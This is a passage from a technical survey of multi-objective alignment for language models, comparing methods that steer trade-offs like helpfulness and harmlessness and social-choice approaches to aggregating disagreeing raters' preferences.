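| Rewarded Soups | $M$ runs | One merged model | One pass |
| MapReduce LoRA | $M$ short runs per round | One merged model | One pass |
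| Multi-objective decoding | $M$ runs | $M$ models, or one with $M$ adapters | $M$ passes |
| Blended denoising | $M$ runs | $M$ models, or one with $M$ adapters | $M$ passes, or one with random selection |
| PRISM | One run with $M+1$ policies | One model with $M+1$ prefixes | $M+1$ passes, run together |

Adapters save a great deal of memory, since three separate models with 7 billion parameters each would together need 42 GB, but they don't reduce the number of passes. PRISM runs its passes as one batch, which keeps the delay per token close to that of a single pass, but the computation and the memory for processing the text still grow with $M+1$.

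Separate experts save the most training when users need many trade-offs. Shi and colleagues covered 11 weightings of two summarisation rewards with two trained experts, while retraining required a run for each mixed weighting. For a developer who needs only one trade-off, a single run on the weighted sum requires less training and no extra passes on each request.

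## Can one model serve every trade-off?

Merging or mixing experts produces intermediate trade-offs by a fixed rule, without checking them in training. A developer can instead train one model that takes the weight vector $w$ as an input, as ParetoSlider does for images. The user changes the trade-off by changing $w$, and each request needs one model and one pass.

Training draws a new weight vector for each prompt from a distribution $p$ and maximises the average weighted reward:

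$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\Big[\sum_iw_iJ_i(w)\Big]$$

Here $J_i(w)$ is the average reward on objective $i$ when the model receives $w$. If $\mu_i$ is the mean weight on objective $i$, the average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_iw_iJ_i(w)\Big]=\sum_i\mu_i\,\mathbb{E}[J_i(w)]+\sum_i\text{Cov}\big(w_i,J_i(w)\big)$$

If a model's output doesn't depend on the preference weights, the covariance is zero, and training the model is the same as training on a weighted sum with the fixed weights $\mu_i$. Only the covariance rewards the model for adjusting its output to the weights, because it grows when users who ask for more of a quality get more of it.

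### How the weights reach the model

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights. The method scores every response in a dataset with all the reward models, adds the scores to that response's prompt, and trains the model to imitate the response. The model learns what a response with a helpfulness score of 1.2 and a harmlessness score of −0.3 looks like, and it learns as much from bad responses as from good ones.

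Few responses in the data score well on every reward, so a second stage creates more. The model writes responses to prompts that specify the maximum value for every reward except one, which is set randomly. Yang and colleagues discard responses that fall below a threshold on every reward and train on the rest.

A user's weights must then become target scores. With $M$ objectives, the default rule is

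$$\text{target}_i=\begin{cases}r_i^{\max}&\text{if } w_i\geq 1/M\\ r_i^{\min}+Mw_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min})&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the minimum and maximum come from the data. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 request the highest score on the first objective and a score 40% of the way up the range on the second. Equal weights request the maximum on everything, a combination that may not exist when the objectives conflict. The model then has to guess what such a response would look like.

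Yang and colleagues report that their method achieves a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups and separate reinforcement learning runs, using about 10% of the GPU hours those separate runs take. Later comparisons were less favorable, probably because the method trains by imitation, which never pushes the model beyond the best responses it has seen.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the weights into the model's parameters. Their adapter adds a sum of simple matrices to each original weight matrix $W_0$, where each simple matrix is the product of a column $u$ and a row $v^\top$:

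$$W=W_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_ju_jv_j^\top+s\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\,u_{k+i}v_{k+i}^\top$$

All users share the first sum. The second gives each objective its own matrix, multiplied by the user's weight for that objective and by a learned scale $s$. The scale is needed because the other multipliers, the singular values $\sigma_j$, were typically between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, and raw weights would have been far larger. As in Rewarded Soups, the parameters change linearly with the weights, but Panacea trains the parts under random mixtures, so the intermediate settings are trained too.

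Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front. The proof assumes that the model can reach the best possible total for every weight vector, which is most of what a reader would want the proof to show. They consider this assumption easy to satisfy, but whether it holds for an adapter with one small matrix per objective in each layer has to be tested empirically.

The simplest way is to write the weights into the prompt as text. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) starts each prompt with a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". Its method, MO-ODPO, samples two responses from the current model, scores both on every objective, and labels the one with the higher weighted total as preferred. It then applies the ordinary DPO loss.

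Each pair therefore has a single label, which depends on the weights. A response that leads by 0.2 on helpfulness and trails by 0.1 on harmlessness wins whenever the helpfulness weight is above one third. If one response leads on both, it wins at any weights, so the pair doesn't help the model learn to adjust its responses to the weights. MO-ODPO thus relies on a starting model that already produces responses with different strengths.

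Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO with Google's PaLM 2 on HH-RLHF and Reddit TL;DR. Its Pareto front was better than those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and reinforcement learning with the same text prefix. Merged experts trained with online DPO scored higher on each single objective but had worse trade-offs at intermediate weightings. On TL;DR, Rewards-in-Context had a well-spread front after one epoch and then stopped improving, while MO-ODPO's front began narrow and widened with training.

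### Which weights to train on

The distribution $p$ matters because all weight vectors share the same parameters and a limited training budget. Training may therefore raise the average score at the expense of weight vectors that are rarely drawn. For example, a change that gains one point on 90% of the weight vectors drawn and loses one point on the other 10% raises the average by 0.8. If a model could learn the best policy for every weight vector separately, $p$ would hardly matter, provided that it covered all of them.

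Most methods draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution with the same parameter $\alpha$ for each objective. The table shows the case of two objectives.

| $\alpha$ | Draws with both weights between 0.2 and 0.8 | Standard deviation of each weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.15 |

Lee and colleagues trained models with each of these settings on HH-RLHF. For harmlessness and helpfulness, $\alpha=5$ worked best. For humour and helpfulness, $\alpha=5$ was the worst of the three and the front collapsed. Sampling near the edges with $\alpha=0.5$ recovered the front.

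Gupta and colleagues found the same reversal between datasets. On HH-RLHF, a low $\alpha$ produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On TL;DR, a high $\alpha$ was instead the problem, as it made responses cluster around one point of the front. They chose 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.7 for TL;DR.

The strength of the conflict may explain this. Harmlessness and helpfulness disagree on about three-quarters of pairs. The extremes are easy to learn, since the model can answer in full or refuse, but it needs practice at intermediate weights. Humour and helpfulness conflict less, as do summary quality and faithfulness, so one response may do fairly well at all central weights. Narrow sampling also keeps the covariance small, so training does little to encourage steering. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and a developer can't determine the right $\alpha$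 from the objectives in advance.

### MAESTRO

MAESTRO, from Lee and colleagues, writes the weights as text ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and adds a description of each objective. It uses the minimax objective introduced earlier, in which the model maximises the average weighted reward while an adversary adjusts the Dirichlet distribution over weights to minimise it. Here the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ has a separate entry for each objective. Without the Dirichlet distribution, the adversary would put all the probability on the single worst weight vector and switch whenever that vector changed. Keeping each entry of $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 100 preserves some spread.

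Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw eight prompts and eight weight vectors $w_j$ from the current distribution, and generate a response to each.
2. Give each response a score $R_j$, the weighted sum of its approximate ranks within the batch on each objective.
3. Update $\alpha$.
4. Draw 64 new prompts with weights from the updated distribution, and train the model on them with PPO, using the raw weighted reward.

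The ranks in step 2 stop a reward with large numbers from controlling the adversary. The update in step 3 is

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta\hat g_i},\qquad \hat g_i=\frac18\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j-\bar R)\big(\log w_{j,i}-\mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big)$$

with $\bar R$ the average score and $\eta$ a step size of 0.1 for two objectives. The last bracket is positive when a draw gave objective $i$ more weight than expected on a logarithmic scale. If such draws score below average, $\hat g_i$ is negative and $\alpha_i$ rises, so they become more common.

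Suppose $\alpha$ starts at (1, 1), where the expected logarithm of each weight is −1. For a draw of (0.5, 0.5), both brackets are 0.31, so a poor score raises both entries of $\alpha$ and concentrates training around the centre. For a draw of (0.9, 0.1), the brackets are 0.89 and −1.30, so a poor score raises the first entry, lowers the second, and moves training towards the first objective. With two objectives, a Dirichlet distribution has one peak in the interior or concentrates at the ends, so it can't focus on two separate hard regions in between.

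Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and TL;DR. The baselines were Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups, Rewards-in-Context, Panacea, and a separate PPO run for each of 11 weight vectors. The table gives training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, hypervolumes for three pairs of objectives, and the lowest weighted reward across the 11 weight vectors. The results are averages over five seeds.

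| Method | GPU hours | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summary quality and faithfulness | Lowest weighted reward, harmless and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.41 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.02 |

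The 11 separate runs took 101.94 hours, or about 9.3 hours each. Training one model for all the weights therefore took no longer than training one for a single weight vector. Lee and colleagues plot the fronts of the separate runs and find that MAESTRO matches or exceeds them.

MAESTRO's lead on BeaverTails is clear, but on summarisation its lead is far smaller than the variation between seeds, and it ranked only third there on average weighted reward. Lee and colleagues also altered two of the baselines. They wrote their own version of Panacea, and they left out a step of Bone Soups because the released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set.

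The method doesn't help where the weights barely matter, because the adversary can only shift training towards some weights if they score worse than others. This is why the method collapsed onto a single point for the nearly unrelated pair of summarisation scorers described earlier.

### What does "worst served" measure?

A low weighted reward can mean that the model has had too little training at those weights, or that no model could do much better. The adversary should respond only to a lack of training.

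The two are easily confused because the attainable reward varies systematically with the weights. Let $V(w)=\max_\pi\sum_iw_iJ_i(\pi)$ be the best possible weighted reward. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so $V$ at equal weights cannot exceed the average of its values at the two extremes. For conflicting objectives it is usually lower, so even a perfectly trained model would look worst somewhere in the middle.

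Using ranks doesn't remove this effect, because ranks correct for the units of the rewards but not for what is attainable at each weight vector. Suppose three responses, written for weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), earn rewards of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the front is the straight line through these points. Each response then earns the highest weighted reward possible for its weights. With exact ranks scaled from 0 to 1, the weighted scores are 1, 0.5 and 1, so the adversary moves towards equal weights even though the response there can't be improved.

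Lee and colleagues acknowledge part of this, calling the score a heuristic that shifts training towards weights with lower feedback relative to the batch, not an exact gradient of the minimax objective. They also observe that the weighted reward is far lower near the centre than at the extremes, and take this as a sign that the adversary finds real conflicts and doesn't collapse onto one objective. But because of convexity, the same pattern should appear even in a model with no training gaps.

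The ablation is more encouraging because it suggests that the adversary does more than pull training towards the centre. On humour and helpfulness, where a centre-heavy distribution failed, MAESTRO did better than all three fixed distributions. On harmlessness and helpfulness, where the centre-heavy distribution already did well, the gain was modest.

A stricter version would score the adversary on the shortfall $V(w)-\sum_iw_iJ_i(w)$. Estimating $V$ normally requires the separate training runs that MAESTRO is meant to avoid, but for a test, the 11 PPO runs would supply an estimate. The lowest weighted reward in the table is still a fair way to compare methods, because the attainable reward is the same for all of them.

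### Rewarding outputs that reveal their weights

*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. In its experiments with MO-ODPO, the rewards of responses generated at different weights overlapped heavily, and rewards at the same weights varied widely. The paper's method, MI-EPO, adds a term for the mutual information between the response and the weights, which measures how much the response reveals about the weights.

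For a response $y$ that the model wrote under weights $w^+$, the method draws unrelated weights $w^-$ and adds the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta_w\,\text{stopgrad}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,w^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,w^+)}\Big)-\beta_w\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,w^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,w^-)}\right)$$

The stop-gradient treats the part with $w^+$ as a constant, so the loss makes $y$ less likely under $w^-$ but never more likely under $w^+$. It does this however close $w^-$ is to $w^+$, and even when the same answer is right for both, as with a simple factual question. A model could also reduce the loss by opening its answers with a phrase that reveals the weights but affects none of the rewards. The preference loss, whose coefficient is ten times as large, has to keep the differences useful.

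Xie and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF. Dispersion is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the rewards at fixed weights, and lower values are meant to show steadier control.

| Task | Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, two objectives | MO-ODPO | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, two objectives | MI-EPO | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
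| HH-RLHF, two objectives | MO-ODPO | 1.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| HH-RLHF, two objectives | MI-EPO | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| HH-RLHF, three objectives | MO-ODPO | 3.12 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| HH-RLHF, three objectives | MI-EPO | 5.84 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the new term. Xie and colleagues state that MI-EPO becomes MO-ODPO when $\beta_w=0$, but setting $\beta_w=0$ leaves a weighted sum of DPO losses with one label per objective, whereas Gupta and colleagues' MO-ODPO uses a single label from the weighted total. In the example with leads of 0.2 and −0.1, the single label flips at a helpfulness weight of one third, while the sum of losses is minimized by a preference probability equal to the weight. The comparison therefore either changes the label rule as well as adding the new term, or uses a baseline that isn't the published MO-ODPO.

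A model can also have low dispersion while behaving erratically. If two rewards each have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, the determinant is $1-\rho^2$, which falls from 1 to 0.36 as $\rho$ goes from 0 to −0.8. A model that switches unpredictably between full answers and refusals has such a strong negative correlation, so it would look steadier than one whose two rewards vary independently.

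### How steerability is tested

The standard test is to run the model at weights of (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9) and so on to (1, 0), and plot the average rewards. An even spread of points shows that the averages respond to the weights, but not that individual responses are compromises. The points could also form a smooth line if the model only changed how often it refused, for example from 30% of the time at one setting to 70% at another.

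Lee and colleagues asked MAESTRO which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed animals. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it compromised by adding advice on licences and local laws to the list. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

Gupta and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare responses at two settings, with the objectives weighted 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8. A method won only if it was better on one objective and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 percentage points higher than those of competing methods. The comparison guards against reward hacking because the judge played no part in training, but two settings provide little evidence about fine control.

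Lee and colleagues instead rescored existing responses with reward models that none of the methods had used in training. MAESTRO kept its lead, while the front of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside the fronts of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. A model that learns to reproduce particular scores seems to depend heavily on the reward models that supplied them.

None of these sweeps is a demanding test of unseen weights. MO-ODPO rounds its training weights to one decimal place, which leaves 11 vectors for two objectives, and the test uses the same 11. MAESTRO draws its training weights from a continuous range, so the test vectors are new but close to ones used in training.

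Changing the objectives is harder. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only its prompt, asking for humour and helpfulness instead. They then repeated the test with the pairs swapped. The model covered most of a front, with a range four to five times that of the model before reinforcement learning. Helpfulness was in both pairs, so only one objective was new each time.

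The starting model may limit how well this works. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with MO-ODPO, the Pareto front stayed collapsed even after several epochs. They suggest that the original result depended on a more steerable model and full fine-tuning. However, Xie and colleagues got useful results from their version with a LoRA adapter, after first training the model to read prompts that contain weights.

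### More than three objectives

MAESTRO and MI-EPO have been tested on at most three objectives, using 13 weight vectors to represent the whole range of trade-offs. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible vectors for three objectives and 92,378 for ten, which is too many to test exhaustively.

Uniform sampling also rarely gives one objective most of the weight when there are many objectives. The chance that a given objective receives more than 80% of the weight is $0.2^{M-1}$, which is 20% for two objectives, 4% for three and about one in two million for ten. A model with ten objectives would almost never be trained on the preferences of a user who cares mainly about one. Panacea compensates by sampling extreme weight vectors more often.

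Zhong and colleagues report that Panacea handled up to ten objectives without levelling off. This is the most ambitious claim for a single model, but the method was among the weakest in the two-objective tests by Lee and colleagues. Those tests used a different implementation, and only a comparison of several methods on the same ten objectives would show whether the design or the implementation caused the weak results.

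## Who sets the weights when people disagree?

Every method so far starts with objectives and weights that have already been chosen. Even a model that takes weights as an input needs default weights for users who don't supply any. Objectives and weights are hardest to choose when the conflict is between people rather than between qualities of an answer, because one group of raters then wants an answer that another group dislikes.

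### What pooled comparisons hide

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and every rater always picks the answer they prefer. The Bradley–Terry fit sets the reward gap so that $\sigma(\text{gap})=0.6$, which gives $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, however strongly each side feels. If the 60% gain 1 unit from A and the 40% lose 5, A changes average welfare by $0.6\times1-0.4\times5=-1.4$, but the reward model still gives A the higher reward. If the 40% lose only 0.1, A raises average welfare by 0.56, but the preference data are the same in both cases.

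Noisy raters reveal a little more about how strongly they feel, because people with weak preferences make more mistakes. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins only 44% of comparisons in the first case, so the fitted reward correctly favours B. But if the majority gains 3 units instead of 1, A wins 57% of comparisons even though choosing it still lowers average welfare by 0.2. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that pooled choices can't reliably identify which answer gives higher average welfare unless the probability that a rater chooses an answer rises linearly with how much better it is for that rater.

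*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs.

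They prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score named after an 18th-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer drawn at random. If each answer can have any score, the loss is lowest when

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

for every answer $y$. The left side is the Borda count, and the right side rises with $r(y)$, so both put the answers in the same order.

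Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted reward puts B first, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. Without C in the data, A would come first, so the result depends on which answers the developer happened to sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but it assumes that raters barely distinguish between near-copies. If C is a slightly worse version of B, and the correction gives each of them half of A's weight, B still comes first.

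Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40% and A wins. Even data cleaning can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the raters' split with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. Doing so ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first.

Pooling isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward ranks answers by average utility if the disagreement is random variation with the same distribution for every answer. Supporters of the Borda count also value it for ranking answers that most people find acceptable highly, while critics say that it favours bland ones.

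### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of rewards instead of one number. In one version, the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and minimises

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

when a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version predicts probabilities for a fixed list of reward values. A wide range suggests that people, or labelling criteria, disagree about the answer.

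The test used HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored a harmful answer to a manipulative prompt above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
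| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over a list of values, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, lowest 1% of the distribution | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the distribution reduced the jailbreak rate only when each answer was scored near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that some raters strongly reject. The answers themselves explained 0.63 and 0.53 of the variation on the separate datasets but 0.41 on the combined one, so the method detected the mixture without labels for it.

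The range of rewards predicted for an answer doesn't identify who disagrees. The loss treats the rewards of the two answers as independent draws, although the same person judges both. A 60% win rate could come from a small gap between the two answers' average rewards and narrow ranges, or from a large gap and wide ranges, so other comparisons are needed to determine the scale of the rewards. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range is a decision to protect the people who object to it most.

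### Maximising average welfare

Average welfare reflects how strongly people feel, which pooled comparisons mostly hide. It would favour telling students about the Pell Grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters who know that intensity counts also have a reason to exaggerate.

It also requires better data. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average if one person's 5 means the same as another's. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater can reveal the mix of rater types under mild assumptions, but a single comparison from each can't show whether everyone is indifferent or the raters are evenly split between strong opposing preferences. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is.

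With one comparison per rater, a developer can limit the loss of average welfare but cannot rule it out. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this loss as the ratio of the best possible average welfare to the average welfare a method achieves in the worst case. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ measures how reliably raters choose the answer they prefer. For large $\eta$, ordinary reward learning without a KL penalty has a worst-case ratio of at least about $\eta$. The best possible guarantee is a ratio of about $\eta/2$, so with $\eta=10$ even the best method might achieve only about a fifth of the attainable welfare. When the model's distance from the reference model is limited, ordinary reward learning can be exponentially worse than the best method.

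### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead maximise the reward of the group that the model serves worst. They first prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. It compares the single-reward policy with a policy trained only for group $u$, and measures both by that group's own reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\text{gap}\ \geq\ \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-q_u)}{D^2}$$

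Here $q_u$ is the group's share of the data, and $\epsilon$ measures how much more its preferences differ from a comparison group's than any other group's do. The other terms describe the reward features, the policy and the KL strength. The gap therefore grows when a group is small and unusual. The proof outline supports the square of $\epsilon(1-q_u)$, which would weaken the bound for small differences but not change this conclusion.

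If two groups want different policies, no single policy can be best for both, whatever reward it was trained on, so "impossibility" is a strong word for this result. MaxMin-RLHF changes how much each group loses, but it can't prevent the loss altogether.

The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the models and repeats. During PPO, each update then improves the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. (MAESTRO's adversary similarly targets the worst-served weight vectors, but these don't represent actual groups.)

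In the main tests, GPT-4 simulated raters with different preferences, and the base model was Tulu2-7B. When group A had ten times as many raters as group B, a single reward model predicted 72% of A's choices but only 42% of B's. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model to the base model for three pairs of groups.

| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
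|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

A single reward clearly failed small minorities. The evidence for MaxMin-RLHF is less clear, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering the raters only for groups of equal size. The fair comparison is therefore with the middle row, where all but one of the differences are under 3 points on a 50-prompt test. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF estimates rewards inaccurately for small minorities, and addresses this by learning traits that the groups share.

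Identifying the worst-off group is also a problem because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding a constant to every score from one group's reward model can change which group has the lowest reward. The developer has to choose a zero point, for example by measuring each group's gain over the reference model.

The ethical objection to this rule is that it lets the smallest loss to the worst-off group outweigh any gain to everyone else. If both groups start level and B is the alternative, the rule rejects A whether the 40% lose 5 units or 0.1. Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is a compromise. An answer worth 2 to each of two people scores 4, while an answer worth 3 to one and 1 to the other has the same average but scores 3.

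### Voting rules

Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions from individual preferences, evaluates voting rules by axioms. One of the weakest, unanimity, requires a rule to rank one answer above another if everyone prefers it. Halpern and colleagues report that ordinary reward learning satisfies unanimity when every answer has its own score, but can violate it when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Changing one feature's weight then changes the scores of many answers, so the learned reward may get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to match others that affect the loss more.

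*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the usual fitting method, but making it efficient for many answers is still an open problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most research in this area treats the answers as an unstructured list, while its own model includes the distances between them.

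Majorities can also form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Nash learning from human feedback handles this by treating training as a game between two policies. It seeks

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a random rater prefers the output of $\pi$. In the cycle, the solution gives each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats every other by majority, the solution always gives that answer.

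Nash learning achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee on average welfare, but it can still do badly in individual cases. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of welfare from answer A, 40% lose 5, and raters always pick the answer they prefer. Nash learning then always chooses A, even though A lowers average welfare. Voting rules avoid having to compare the strength of different people's feelings, but this disadvantages a minority that feels strongly.

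### Leaving the choice to each user

A developer can let users set their own weights, or infer each user's weights, instead of choosing one compromise for everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that place users in a shared low-dimensional space and estimate each person's position from a few choices. They also report concern that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

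Letting users set the weights suits matters of taste, such as length or humour. It is a poor way to decide how much harmlessness should count, because a user who asks how to make a bomb could lower that weight while other people bear the risk.

### Which rules can a weight vector express?

Suppose each group's reward is an objective, measured on a common scale.

| Rule | Can a weight vector express it? |
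|---|---|
| Average welfare | Yes, with each group's share of the population as its weight |
| Worst-off group | Yes, but training has to find the weights |
| Borda count | Only if each group's reward is replaced by the share of other answers that the group ranks lower |
| Nash learning | No fixed weights on the groups' rewards, since an answer's value depends on the rival policy |
| Each user's choice | Yes, with a separate vector for each user |

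Because the achievable averages form a convex set, some weight vector selects the same option as the worst-off rule. In the example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 5, any weight above one-sixth on the minority selects B. But this threshold depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss, so a weight set before they are known can't guarantee the same choice as the rule.

### Weights that adapt during training

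Other methods set the weights from measurements taken during training. Each has its own standard for what deserves more weight.

*SAW* sets weights using each reward's coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass probability $p$, this is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or 4.4 when 5% of outputs pass and 0.2 when 95% do. Objectives with more room to improve therefore get more weight. But random noise also raises the coefficient, and adding a constant to a reward changes the coefficient without changing any preference.

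*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests two approaches. One keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest model has expanded the Pareto front. This factor is the same for every output in a training step, so it cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With GRPO and a focus on accuracy, the method still scored 85.0% on mathematics problems with 619 tokens per answer, compared with 83.2% and 701 tokens for fixed weights. Differences of this size may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

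The other approach ignores the developer's preferences and updates each weight by

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu},\qquad I_i=\nabla J_i\cdot\sum_k\nabla J_k$$

before rescaling the weights to sum to one. Here $\eta$ and $\mu$ control the speed of the update. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, this matched the best fixed weighting on accuracy, at 83.6%, with 650 tokens per answer instead of 831. The weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

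This standard favours objectives that agree. If two objectives have a gradient of 1 and a third has a gradient of −1, their influence scores are 1, 1 and −1, so the third loses weight. MGDA, by contrast, would give the third objective half of the total weight. If the third objective is harmlessness, choosing between these algorithms is also a value judgment about how much harmlessness should count.

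### Meta-Aligner

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, train a separate network to choose weights for each prompt. Their method, MEAL, repeats four steps:

1. The weight network reads a prompt and produces a weight vector $w$. A small layer turns $w$ into a vector that is added to the language model's final internal state, just before it scores the next token.
2. The model writes responses with these weights, the reward models score them, and MEAL keeps the top 70%.
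3. With the weight network fixed, the model trains to imitate the responses it kept.
4. With the model fixed, the weight network trains to make those responses more probable, and to bring its weights closer to a reference computed from the rewards.

The reference weights are

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{e^{r_k(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{r_l(x,y)/\tau}}$$

with $\tau=0.5$. A response that scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness gives reference weights of 0.88 and 0.12. These weights describe what the response achieved, not what the user needed. They also depend on the arbitrary zero of each reward model. If every harmlessness score were 3 points higher, the same response would give weights of 0.02 and 0.98.

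The other signal, the probability of the chosen responses, favours weights for which the current model already gives those responses a high probability. Neither signal contains information about which trade-off people would want for the prompt, except through the reward models' scores.

The weights also have a limited effect on the text, because the added vector depends only on $w$ and so changes a given token's score by the same amount at every position. For example, it can make apologies more likely throughout a response, but it can't directly make a warning more likely only after a risky instruction.

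Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B for Reddit summaries and Qwen3-4B for HH-RLHF dialogue. They varied the requested weights and plotted average rewards on 2,000 prompts. In dialogue, MEAL had the best trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness and between helpfulness and humour. For harmlessness against humour, Rewards-in-Context scored very highly at two settings but was unstable at others. On summaries, which two scorers rated for quality, MEAL did about as well as Rewarded Soups. In one example, a user asked whether touring musicians are usually unfaithful. MEAL's answer largely agreed and mentioned unnamed studies when all the weight was on helpfulness, but called the claim exaggerated when it was all on harmlessness.

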